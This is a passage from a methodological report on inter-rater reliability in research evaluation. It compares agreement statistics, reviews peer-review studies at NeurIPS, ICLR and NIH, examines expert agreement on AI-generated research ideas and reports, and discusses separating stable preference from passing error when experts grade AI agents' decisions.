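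If A and B are choosing the best decisions, consistency matters, because they rank the decisions the same way and would choose the same ones. If there is a pass mark, absolute agreement matters. For example, if a lab reviews every decision graded below 3, it would review one decision under A's grades and three under B's.

Consistency is enough for a ranking only if the same experts grade every item. At a conference, different papers get different reviewers, so a paper with three harsh reviewers will rank lower than it should unless someone first corrects for differences in leniency.

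Differences in leniency affect agreement more in some datasets than in others. Cortes and Lawrence fitted this kind of model to about 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014 and got variances of 1.28 for papers, 0.24 for reviewers' leniency and 1.27 for the residual. These give an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.46 and a consistency ICC of 0.50, so correcting for leniency made little difference. Among the biomedical experts that Ward and colleagues studied, leniency varied more than the papers did, and correcting for it would raise the reliability of a single rating from 0.18 to about 0.24.

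Many studies of grant proposals use a simpler "one-way" ICC, which has one term for the item and one for everything else. It doesn't require knowing who gave which score, but it can't separate a rater's leniency from the other differences between scores of the same item. With many items, it is almost the same as the numerical version of Krippendorff's alpha.

### Rankings and pairwise choices

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. It takes every possible pair of items and checks whether both experts put the same one higher (a concordant pair) or opposite ones (a discordant pair):

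tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Tau-b, a common variant for rankings with ties, divides instead by the square root of (pairs that A didn't tie) × (pairs that B didn't tie). A and B both tie the second and third decisions and agree on the other nine pairs, so tau-b is 9 / √(9 × 9) = 1. Tau doesn't measure leniency or the size of the gaps between ratings, so an expert who thinks all five decisions were terrible can have a tau of 1 with an expert who admires them all.

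Ranks ignore how lenient each reviewer is, which can be an advantage. In *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues (2023) studied 3,156 applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. Reviewers first scored their applications and then ranked them. They agreed more on the ranks (ICC 0.59) than on the scores (ICC 0.54). In a second round, for the top third of applications, the ICC was 0.38 for the ranks and 0.25 for the scores. Ranking also forced reviewers to separate applications they had scored equally, and 84% of reviewers had at least one such tie in the first round.

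But the funder had to turn each reviewer's ranks into percentiles, which assumes that every reviewer received an equally good batch. That assumption is risky for agent logs, because if one expert receives a log full of blunders and another a log of competent work, the least bad blunder and the best competent decision will get the same percentile.

In pairwise choices, an expert sees two options, such as two possible next experiments, and picks the better one. The natural statistic is the share of pairs on which two experts pick the same option. If the order of the options is random, chance agreement is 50%, so 75% agreement is halfway from chance to perfect. This share doesn't show how strongly the experts feel. It also depends heavily on which pairs they see, because almost any experts will agree on most easy pairs.

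Researchers should choose a rule for scoring ties before anyone looks at the answers. Suppose two experts compare 100 pairs. They pick the same option in 60 and opposite options in 20, and in the other 20 only one of them calls a tie. Dropping the ties gives 75% agreement, and counting them as disagreements gives 60%. Dropping them inflates agreement, since experts tend to call ties on the hard pairs. A reasonable rule is to give full credit when both call a tie and half credit when only one does, which gives 70%. Linear weighted kappa gives the same credits on a three-grade scale (first option better, no difference, second option better) and also corrects for chance.

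The table shows the results for the opening example, where A gives 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and B gives 1, 2, 2, 3, 4.

| Statistic | Result | Best suited to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | Verdicts, as a supplement | Chance, size of the gap |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 | Verdicts from two raters | Size of the gap |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.29 | Grades from two raters | Why they differ |
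| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.68 | Grades from two raters | Why they differ; small gaps cost little |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.65 | Many raters, missing grades | Who gave which grade |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic | 0.78 | Grades, as a supplement | Whether raters can tell items apart |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.72 | Scores with a pass mark | Uneven steps between grades |
| Consistency ICC | 1 | Rankings by the same raters | Leniency, uneven steps |
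| Kendall's tau-b | 1 | Complete rankings | Leniency, size of the gap |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | Choices between two options | Strength of preference |

### The reliability of an average

People rarely act on a single expert's grade. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability is *r* = 0.3, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.56, the average of five has 0.68, and the average of ten has 0.81. Solving the same formula for *r* gives a single reviewer's reliability from the NeurIPS committees' averages.

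Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, used the same logic on proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had 412 scientists each score three of 48 proposals, so that each proposal got about 26 reviews. They estimated that an average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take twelve to reach 0.5. Both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for one review. For a proposal's significance, probably the criterion closest to research taste, it would take 17 reviewers to reach 0.5 if only the order of the proposals mattered, and 21 if the scores themselves did, because some reviewers score more leniently than others.

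What people gain from averaging is easier to see in terms of choices. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, show that if quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the share of the best items that a panel manages to select depends only on the reliability of its average and on how many items it selects. Suppose experts want to keep the better half of a large set of decisions. With a reliability of 0.34, one expert's grades would find 70% of the decisions that belong in that half, and an average of three experts would find 78%. Tossing a coin would find 50%. ("Better" here refers only to shared quality.)

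The formula assumes that raters judge independently, and Cortes and Lawrence's results suggest how much this can matter. They reported a reliability of 0.50 for a single reviewer and a correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores, which were averages over at least three reviewers. They considered these figures consistent, but by the Spearman–Brown formula the averages should have had a correlation of about 0.75, three standard errors above the observed value. One plausible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee had read each other's reviews and discussed the paper. Their scores would then have agreed partly because of this contact, but under a model that assumed independence, all the agreement would have been attributed to the paper.

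Mock NIH panels show the same effect more clearly. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, alpha was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, as each panel had reached its own consensus. So a coefficient for agent decisions should use the grades experts gave before discussion, even if they later revise them.

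### When all the items are about equally good

As with the ICLR reviews, reliability can fall because the items have become more alike. If the variance between items and the variance of the errors are both 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the variance between items drops to 0.25 and the error variance stays at 1, the ICC falls to 0.2.

Hesselberg and colleagues found a real case among four Norwegian funders that use a seven-point scale. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores were on average only 0.54 points away from the mean score for the same application, the smallest distance of the four. At the Kavli Trust the figure was 1.00, the largest. Yet the ICC for a single review was 0.18 at Dam and 0.26 at Kavli. Dam's scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, about half of Kavli's 1.64, so there was much less variation for its reviewers to agree about. (Kavli had only twelve reviewers, so its figures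 are rough.)

A dispute about NIH grants centers on this effect. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated NIH review with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The estimated ICC was exactly 0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.14. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research, and others later cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

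All 25 applications, however, had won funding on their first or second submission, which put them in roughly the top 18%. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) replied with two datasets that covered the full range of quality. The ICC of a single review was 0.34 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.37) for 2,076 NIH applications and 0.37 (0.22 to 0.52) for 72 applications to another biomedical program. The average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.61 in the NIH data and 0.64 in the other dataset. When they removed the worst-scoring NIH applications, a little over 30% of the total, the ICC estimate fell to exactly zero.

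They also point out that with only two or three reviews per application, the usual estimate can easily be zero when the true value is above zero. The method takes the variation between applications' average scores, subtracts what reviewers' disagreements alone would produce, and reports zero if the result is negative.

Their reply shows convincingly that a zero among the best applications doesn't mean that reviewers are guessing in general, but it may overstate how much of Pier and colleagues' result comes from the narrow range. Erosheva and colleagues picked the "best" applications using the same scores that they then analyzed, which narrows the range of average scores more than a selection by other people would. In a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed quality, having separate reviewers with a reliability of 0.61 pick the top 18% would lower the ICC of a single new review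 from 0.34 to about 0.21, which is still above Pier and colleagues' interval. Even a perfect selection would leave it at about 0.10. Forscher and colleagues' data also suggest that the narrow range doesn't fully explain the low agreement. Half of their 48 proposals were versions that NIH had initially turned down, and each proposal had about 26 reviews, yet the reliability of a single review was only about 0.08. However, NIH eventually funded revised versions of the rejected proposals, so the range was still narrower than usual.

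The two sides disagree less than it seems. UW–Madison, where Pier worked, described the finding as showing that reviewers could not tell the remaining proposals apart once the weaker ones were gone, which is compatible with an ICC of 0.34 for all applications. Reliability over the full range is the right figure for a funder weeding out poor proposals, but one choosing among finalists needs the reliability among finalists, even if it is low.

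An agreement coefficient for agent decisions applies only to the mix of decisions that were rated. Researchers could raise it just by adding obvious blunders to the set, or lower it by asking only about close calls.

### A choice for agent decisions

Suppose a few experts grade agent decisions from 1 to 5, and each decision goes to two or three of them in overlapping combinations. The best main statistic is probably the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single grade, estimated from a model with separate terms for the decision, the expert and the remaining variation.

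Such a model can use every grade, whereas ordinary weighted kappa doesn't work here because no expert has seen every decision. Krippendorff's alpha can also use every grade, but it doesn't separate leniency from other disagreement. Leniency matters because different experts grade different decisions, so a harsh expert affects the ranking as well as the number of decisions below a pass mark. The model also yields the consistency ICC, and the difference between the two ICCs shows how much researchers could gain by correcting for leniency. They can use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate what another expert per decision would add.

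The experts need to grade some of the same logs. If expert A grades one log and expert B grades another, nobody can tell whether A's grades are lower because A is harsher or because the agent in A's log did worse.

The ICC treats the steps between grades as equal, so the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha is a useful check. With only three experts, the estimate of how much leniency varies will be very imprecise, and it's more informative to report each expert's average grade on the decisions they share. Because decisions within a log are related, the model should also include a term for the log, and the confidence interval should come from resampling whole logs instead of single decisions. Otherwise the experts may seem good at judging decisions when they are mostly telling good logs from bad ones.

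The coefficient should never appear alone. Readers also need:

- the numbers of experts, decisions and logs, and how many decisions each pair of experts shares
- how the researchers chose the decisions, and how often the experts used each grade
- the three variances themselves, since a low ICC can come from inconsistent experts or from similar decisions
- how often two experts give the same grade, and how often they are within one point
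- for serious mistakes, the share of one expert's lowest grades that a second expert also gives

Even together, these statistics can't separate error from taste if each expert grades each decision only once. An ICC of 0.3 could come from experts who grade carelessly, or from careful experts who differ in taste and would each give the same grades again next month.

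## How far experts agree about research proposed or done by AI

In most studies of AI-written ideas, proposals, reports and reviews, experts agree about as weakly as reviewers do at conferences. A few studies find much higher agreement, but they used either items that differed a lot or very few items. None of these studies asked experts to grade the individual decisions in an agent log.

### Scores for novelty

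In *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) ran a blind comparison of research ideas from experts and from a language model, with more than 100 natural language processing researchers taking part. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reused that study's ratings to test an automated measure of novelty, and also checked how well the experts had agreed.

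Several experts independently scored each of 98 ideas for novelty from 1 to 10. Two experts gave the same idea the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Their scores differed by 1.8 points on average. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24 with the scores treated as ordered grades and 0.26 with them treated as numbers.

Experts would match only slightly less often than this by chance. If the scores were normally distributed with the spread these figures imply, two experts scoring different ideas picked at random would give the same score about 15% of the time and come within one point of each other about 43% of the time.

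The alpha of 0.26 is roughly the reliability of one expert's score, and it is at the low end of the estimates for a single NeurIPS reviewer (0.26 to 0.32). It also implies that two experts asked which of two randomly chosen ideas was more novel would agree about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Low agreement between experts limits how well anyone can predict their scores, but the limit is higher than the agreement itself. Liu and colleagues instead argue that no automated method should be expected to agree with an expert more than experts agree with each other, so their own method's correlation of 0.37 with the average expert score is close to the practical maximum. But two experts' scores both contain error, while a perfect measure of the quality that both scores reflect would contain none. Since the correlation between two experts is 0.26, such a measure would have a correlation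 of about 0.51 (the square root of 0.26) with one expert's scores, and about 0.64 with the average of two experts' scores. GPT-5.2, one of the language models in the same test, reached 0.425.

### Choosing between two proposals

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers. Each vote compared proposals by two AI systems that had received the same titles and abstracts as background. The voters didn't know which systems had written the proposals. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would be "more willing to invest time and resources in", which is very close to a question about research taste. They could also call a tie or say that both proposals were bad, and either answer counted as a tie.

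On the part of the material that at least two researchers voted on, they agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which they take as a sign of meaningful consensus.

These two figures do not fit together. Across the whole dataset, 44.4% of the votes on overall quality went to the first proposal, 45.0% to the second and 10.6% to a tie. With half credit when only one of two votes is a tie, random votes would agree 50.6% of the time, which is the baseline that Chen and colleagues use when they compare language models with the experts. If the 56.8% follows the same rule, then

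agreement beyond chance = (0.568 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.13

The 56.8% might instead count only exact matches. Random votes would match exactly 41.1% of the time, so agreement beyond chance would be 0.27. The leaderboard that Chen and colleagues built from the votes supports this reading. Its ratings run from 675 to 1,294 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead normally means ten-to-one odds of winning. With ratings this far apart, two experts who shared only the average preference for stronger systems would agree on about 63% of pairs under the half-credit rule, more than the observed 56.8%.

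An alpha of 0.61 is impossible under either reading of the 56.8%. Alpha could be at most about 0.39, even if the 56.8% counts only exact matches and, whenever one rater chose a tie, the other chose a winner, which would make the disagreements as mild as possible. The reported alpha either measures something other than agreement on individual pairs or is a mistake.

Despite this disagreement, the ranking of the 24 systems was very stable. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly dropped half of the experts and recalculated the ranking, it correlated with the original at 0.98 on average. This figure is slightly inflated because the original ranking includes the votes of the half that stayed. Two separate halves would probably correlate at about 0.92, which is still high. Each system took part in more than 400 comparisons, so most of the disagreement averaged out.

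A stable ranking can still reflect a shared preference for something other than good ideas. When two systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time, and correcting for length changed the ranking noticeably (the corrected and original rankings had a correlation of 0.84). Longer proposals may be better because they contain more detail, or they may just look more thorough.

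### Reports written by AI

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked AI-written reports that answer research questions from the literature. They ranked the reports in groups of three, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each group, which gave 600 pairs of reports to compare. The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs, if a tie from only one of them counts as a disagreement.

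Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if these one-sided ties earn half credit. But even if all of the 45% of pairs without an exact match earned half credit, the total would be only 77.5%. Full credit would produce 82.9% if about 28% of the pairs had a one-sided tie. In that case, half credit would give 69%, and random rankings with as many ties would match exactly on a little over a third of the pairs, so chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.3.

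### Criticisms of papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked experts to judge individual criticisms of papers rather than whole proposals. They split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 criticisms. A scientist from the paper's field judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The 45 scientists worked in the physical, biological and health sciences rather than machine learning.

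A second scientist judged 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, on how significant it was (on a three-level scale) 59.9% of the time, and on whether it was well supported 88.0% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1 to kappa because most criticisms were correct and well supported. By AC1, agreement was "almost perfect" for correctness (0.82) and evidence (0.86), but the kappas were only 0.28 and 0.12.

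The low kappas are more informative here. Scientists judged significance only for criticisms they considered correct, so both must have called the 743 criticisms with two significance judgments correct. The percentage agreement implies that both called another 36 incorrect and that they split on the other 129. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. When one called the evidence insufficient, the other agreed about 19% of the time. The two scientists' ratings would therefore give quite different lists of an AI reviewer's mistakes.

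The study also found that experts make mostly different criticisms when they aren't given a list to judge. Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a match in another reviewer's report on the same paper, although 43.8% were about the same part of the paper. (A language model did the matching, and Kim and colleagues corrected for its error rate.) Yet scientists who read these criticisms one at a time judged most of them correct. So two experts who write different comments on a project may not disagree, since each might accept the other's points.

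### Studies with higher agreement

*SoundnessBench* tests whether language models can tell sound research plans from unsound ones. To build it, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,099 submissions to ICLR into proposals by removing the results. Twelve machine learning researchers then judged 327 of these as sound or unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study can't measure how well the experts agree with each other. Their judgments can still be compared with the soundness scores given by the original ICLR reviewers, who had seen the full papers.

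Ho and colleagues scored the language models against both sets of labels, and those scores are enough to work out how the labels overlap:

| | ICLR reviewers: sound | ICLR reviewers: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: sound** | 69 | 17 |
| **Expert: unsound** | 50 | 191 |

The labels match on 260 of the 327 proposals (79.5%), and kappa is 0.53. This agreement is much higher than in the studies above, but Ho and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers gave similar soundness scores, and left out those with middling averages. An expert should match the reviewers much more easily on the clear cases that remain. The ICLR label also averages several people's scores, so it contains less error than a single expert's verdict would.

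Most of the disagreements between the experts and the reviewers go in one direction. The experts rejected 42% of the proposals the reviewers considered sound, but accepted only 8% of those the reviewers considered unsound. Good results may have reassured the reviewers about plans that look doubtful on their own, or the experts may simply have been harsher.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest kappas. It studies an AI system trained to write more creative proposals. Two people compared some of the system's proposals with reference proposals. They agreed on which would have more impact 80.0% of the time (kappa 0.63) and on which was more original 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.77).

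These percentages fit 12 agreements on impact and 13 on originality, out of 15 shared comparisons. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for agreement on impact runs from 52% to 96%. If the level of chance agreement stays the same, kappa could be between about 0.10 and 0.92 for impact and between about 0.29 and 0.97 for originality. The results are compatible with near-perfect agreement and with agreement as weak as in the larger studies. Measuring a true kappa of 0.3 to within 0.1 would take about 350 shared items if each verdict were equally common.

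The comparisons may also have been easy. An automated judge of impact rated untrained models' proposals above the reference proposals less than 4% of the time. For the trained system, the figure was about 30%, but the judge still rated the reference as clearly stronger in many comparisons.

### Whole agent projects

There is even less evidence on complete projects by AI agents. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected both agents' papers, but two projects are too few for any agreement coefficient to mean much. Kappa is undefined when every grader rejects every paper, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 100%.

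People can agree that a project failed but disagree about why, as Kirgis and colleagues did. Experts who rate an agent's decisions have to answer the second, harder question, because they must say which choices were at fault.

### When agreement rises

The table puts the main results side by side. Most of the chance levels are calculated from other published figures.

| What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement | By chance | Beyond chance |
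|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of an idea, 1 to 10 | Several | 19.6% exact | About 15% | 0.26 (alpha) |
| Better of two AI proposals | At least 2 | 56.8% | 51% or 41% | 0.13 or 0.27 |
| Better of two AI reports | 2 | 55.0% | A little over a third | About 0.3 |
| Whether a criticism is correct | 2 | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 |
| How significant it is | 2 | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 |
| Whether it has enough evidence | 2 | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 |
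| Soundness of a plan | 1, plus ICLR label | 79.5% | 56% | 0.53 |
| Impact of a proposal | 2 | 80.0% | 47% | 0.63 |
| Originality of a proposal | 2 | 86.7% | 43% | 0.77 |

Agreement seems to rise when the items differ more. When Hwang and colleagues kept only three of their six systems, one strong, one middling and one weak, the experts agreed substantially more than they had over all six. The high kappa for soundness fits the same explanation, as do the NIH studies in which reliability fell sharply among the best applications. However, the number of systems alone doesn't predict agreement. Hwang and colleagues list other tests of AI reports, and one with seven systems had a kappa of 0.87, while one with three had 68% agreement.

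Experts did not agree much more when asked narrower questions. Chen and colleagues' experts also voted on novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity. Specificity is the easiest of these to check, because it asks which proposal gives more concrete technical detail, but the experts agreed on it 55.9% of the time, slightly less than on overall quality. Agreement beyond chance on the five questions was between 0.27 and 0.32 if the percentages count exact matches, or between 0.04 and 0.13, and highest for overall quality, if they include half credit. Perhaps experts formed one general impression and used it to answer every question. That would explain why the systems' ratings on the five questions had correlations above 0.95 with each other, though better systems may also just be better at everything.

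On more factual questions, the scientists agreed a higher percentage of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was no higher. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.28 for whether a criticism was correct and 0.31 for whether it was significant, even though correctness seems more a matter of fact and significance more a matter of judgment. The two kappas aren't perfectly comparable, because kappa is sensitive to how evenly raters use the categories, and the scientists used the three levels of significance more evenly than they used "correct" and "incorrect".

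Liu and colleagues report a contrary result. Two people rated how relevant papers from a search were to a given idea, on a scale from 0 to 2, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.64. The question was narrow and fairly factual. But the papers came from two search systems with very different average ratings (1.59 and 1.02), so a larger contrast between the papers may explain part of the agreement.

For agent logs, this suggests that splitting one grade into several narrow ones won't by itself make experts agree much more. They should agree more on questions that the log can settle, such as how many examples a test used, but even those need careful reading. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study checked criticisms against manuscripts that averaged 8,820 words, often with supplementary files and code. Some of their disagreements about correctness may have arisen because one scientist missed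 a passage that the other had found.

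## Separating stable preference from passing error

An agreement statistic measures how much experts' ratings differ, but not whether the same experts would differ in the same way next month. To find out, researchers need each expert to rate the same work again, or at least some sign that the differences follow a pattern. They have hardly ever collected second ratings of machine learning research, and the best-known estimate of how much of the disagreement is "subjective" uses ratings that each expert gave only once.

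### The model behind the 50% figure

That estimate comes from NeurIPS 2014, where Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to correct reviewers' scores for leniency. It splits each score into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is reviewer *j*'s score for paper *i*, f_i is the paper's shared quality, b_j is the reviewer's leniency, and ε_ij is whatever remains. Each reviewer gave only about four scores, too few to estimate every term freely, so the model treats each term as a random draw from a normal distribution. This leaves mainly the three variances to estimate.

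The model estimates the variance in shared quality from how much different reviewers' scores for the same paper tend to be high or low together, and the variance in leniency from how much one reviewer's scores for different papers do. All other variation goes into the remainder.

With leniency removed, the remainder makes up half of the variance (the fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, in the order of the formula). Cortes and Lawrence conclude that half of a typical calibrated score is the individual reviewer's opinion. They suggest that reviewers differ in expertise or perspective, or weigh originality, clarity, significance and technical quality differently when combining them into the single score required by the form.

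These are reasonable guesses, but the model can't test them. The remainder also includes tiredness, haste and misreadings. Suppose we split it further:

ε_ij = stable preference + passing error

The 1.27 could be 1.00 of preference and 0.27 of error, or the reverse. Because each reviewer scored each paper only once, both splits predict the same pattern of scores, and even a hundred times as many papers wouldn't tell them apart.

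Researchers can therefore interpret the same remaining disagreement as either error or taste. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) assumes that each paper has one true quality and that reviewers' scores scatter around it, more widely for some reviewers than for others. Reviewers whose scores scatter less are considered more accurate and get more weight, so a careful reviewer with unusual taste would be treated as inaccurate and get less.

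Late reviews at NeurIPS 2014 show how hard it is to tell stable preference from passing error. Reviews that arrived after the deadline were about 100 words shorter, out of roughly 2,400, and they were slightly less confident and more generous. The correlation between the two committees' scores fell while the organizers were chasing these reviews and recovered during the discussion. Haste would explain this as passing error, but reviewers who submit late may also have different standards from those who submit on time. Cortes and Lawrence caution that the changes in correlation are very uncertain.

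### The 50% is probably too low

The model also seems to overstate how much reviewers agree. If a single reviewer's reliability were 0.50, the two committees' average scores would have correlated at about 0.75, not the observed 0.55.

Cortes and Lawrence don't calculate the reliability of a single reviewer, but a correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviewers' scores implies a value of about 0.29. Allowing for the standard error of 0.065, the range is roughly 0.19 to 0.41. The 2021 experiment gives a similar estimate (0.26 to 0.32).

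The committees' decisions also fit the lower figure better. In Cortes and Lawrence's simulation of a conference with three reviewers per paper and 50% subjectivity, a second committee accepted about 62% of the papers that the first had accepted. The real figure was about 51%. A similar calculation with a correlation of 0.55 between the committees' average scores gives about 52%. The decisions alone are weak evidence, since the real figure has a standard error of 8 points, but they are consistent with the scores.

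Any explanation of why the model predicts too high a correlation is conjecture. But imperfect correction for leniency can't explain much of the gap, because the model predicts a correlation of about 0.72 even without any correction.

The likeliest explanation is still that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other. If this accounts for the whole gap, only about 0.94 of the 1.28 of "shared quality" would carry over to another committee, and the other 0.34 would belong to the committee. A single reviewer's reliability would then be 0.37. (The estimate of 0.29 assumes no such influence.)

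Huang finds a similar gap at ICLR. In Huang's model of final scores, the share of variance due to papers ranges from 38% to 58% by year. Even the lowest figure, for 2021, is higher than the NeurIPS experiment of that year implies. Huang suspects that the model counts agreement reached in discussion as quality. One sign of this is that a paper's reviewers all gave the same score more often than the model predicts (23.7% of papers in 2020, against a predicted 19.2%).

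Area chairs may also have chosen reviewers who think alike, in which case the model would have counted one committee's shared taste as quality. Whatever the reason, the remainder at NeurIPS was probably nearer two thirds of a calibrated score than half, and all of it still has to be divided between preference and error.

### Rating the same item twice

Researchers can separate stable preference from passing error by asking the same people to rate the same items again after a delay, without seeing their first ratings. Only the disagreement that comes from stable preference should reappear.

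This takes two correlations. The between-rater correlation compares two people's ratings of the same items. The within-rater correlation compares one person's first and second ratings. A rater's leniency doesn't affect either, because adding a constant to all of someone's scores leaves a correlation unchanged. If V_shared, V_pref and V_error are the variances of shared quality, stable preference and passing error, then

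between-rater correlation = V_shared / (V_shared + V_pref + V_error)

within-rater correlation = (V_shared + V_pref) / (V_shared + V_pref + V_error)

The between-rater correlation is the part of the variance that raters share. The within-rater correlation minus the between-rater correlation is the part due to stable preference, and 1 minus the within-rater correlation is the part due to passing error.

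For example, suppose the variances are 0.30 for shared quality, 0.25 for preference and 0.35 for error, which add up to 0.90. Ratings by two experts will correlate at 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33, and two ratings by the same expert will correlate at 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.61. Shared quality therefore accounts for 33% of the variance, preference for 28% and error for 39%.

Usually the more interesting question is how much of the *disagreement* is preference. Shared quality doesn't contribute to disagreement, so

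preference share of disagreement = (within − between) / (1 − between)

In the example this is 0.25 / 0.60, or 42%.

A low between-rater correlation says nothing about this share. If experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.30, about what the NeurIPS experiments imply for single reviewers, the answer depends entirely on how consistent each expert is:

| Correlation between one expert's two ratings | Disagreement due to stable preference | Disagreement due to passing error |
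|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.70 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 14% |

In the first row, experts agree with each other as much as they agree with their own repeat ratings, so all the disagreement is passing error. In the last row, careful experts disagree because they want different things. A conference or lab where each expert rated each direction only once couldn't tell which row applied.

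### Private and shared taste in faces

The clearest use of this method is in research on attractiveness. Psychologists had long concluded that people agree about which faces are attractive, because ratings averaged over large groups were very reliable. In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) objected that averages over a large enough group are reliable even when its members agree only weakly. He measured stable preference, which he called "private taste" and defined as a judge's replicable disagreement with shared standards.

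In the first of three experiments, 31 people rated 77 photographs of faces from 1 to 7. A week later they rated them all again in a new random order. The average correlation was about 0.40 between two people and 0.74 between one person's two sessions. Shared taste accounted for 34% of the total variance, private taste for 33%, differences in leniency for 13% and unexplained error for 18%.

Leaving leniency aside, about 64% of the disagreement was therefore preference that stayed stable for at least a week. The same calculation gives 60% for the second experiment, which used a racially diverse set of faces and raters, and 57% for the third, in which 100 students rated 54 faces.

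Hönekopp also compared faces of middling attractiveness with those at the two extremes. Private taste made up 84% of the stable variance among the middling faces, but only 35% among the extreme ones. The variance from private taste was nearly the same in both sets (0.64 in one and 0.68 in the other). The variance from shared taste rose from 0.13 among the middling faces to 1.26 among the extreme ones, because the extreme faces differed more from one another.

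With agent decisions, too, this comparison would depend on how many close calls and blunders the set contained. The preference share of disagreement avoids this problem because it doesn't include shared quality.

Differences in leniency also partly reflected real preferences. In the third experiment, people who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look at the faces longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. Hönekopp takes this as evidence that they liked the faces more and weren't just using the scale differently. Similarly, an expert who gives every agent decision a low rating may really think the decisions are poor, so adjusting ratings for leniency can remove some genuine disagreement.

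The balance between private and shared taste also depends on the question. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) found that shared variance was larger for simple, directly observable judgments, such as how masculine a face looks, while individual variance was larger for complex ones, such as how trustworthy it looks. The paper's Chicago Booth version adds that yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than graded ones. The pattern may not hold for research. Judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing seems much closer to judging trustworthiness than masculinity, which would suggest a lot of private taste, but the scientists who judged criticisms of papers for Kim and colleagues agreed no better beyond chance about correctness than about significance.

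The 57% to 64% from faces should not be applied to reviewers, because reviewers are far more likely to make errors. Rating a face takes a few seconds and nobody can misread it, but an expert who reads a long agent log can miss the one line that matters.

### Nobody has done this for machine learning

No published study appears to have had machine learning experts rate the same papers, proposals or agent decisions twice without knowing their first ratings. Studies of grant panels sometimes refer to "test–retest reliability", but they typically mean that a second panel of different people reviewed the same proposals. This is the same design as the NeurIPS one and has the same limitation.

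Only indirect evidence exists, and it is mixed. The best evidence of stable preference is probably Ward and colleagues' analysis of H1 Connect, which found that individual experts consistently rewarded particular attributes. A preference that recurs across different papers counts as stable even if nobody rates the same paper twice. However, this method misses any preference that the attributes don't capture, and no similar analysis exists yet for machine learning.

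Authors' rankings of their own papers also suggest that careful reading doesn't remove disagreement. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked NeurIPS authors to rank the papers they had submitted. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which of two was better about a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had ranked them at random. Co-authors should know their papers far better than reviewers do, so missed facts are a less likely explanation here. But each author ranked the papers only once, and some might have ranked two similar papers differently a week later.

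Questions that call for more taste may produce less agreement. In 2014 NeurIPS reviewers also had to say whether a paper was different enough to have a major impact. The committees' average answers correlated at 0.27, equivalent to about 0.11 for a single reviewer, while their average quality scores correlated at 0.55. Part of the drop is due to the impact question having only two possible answers.

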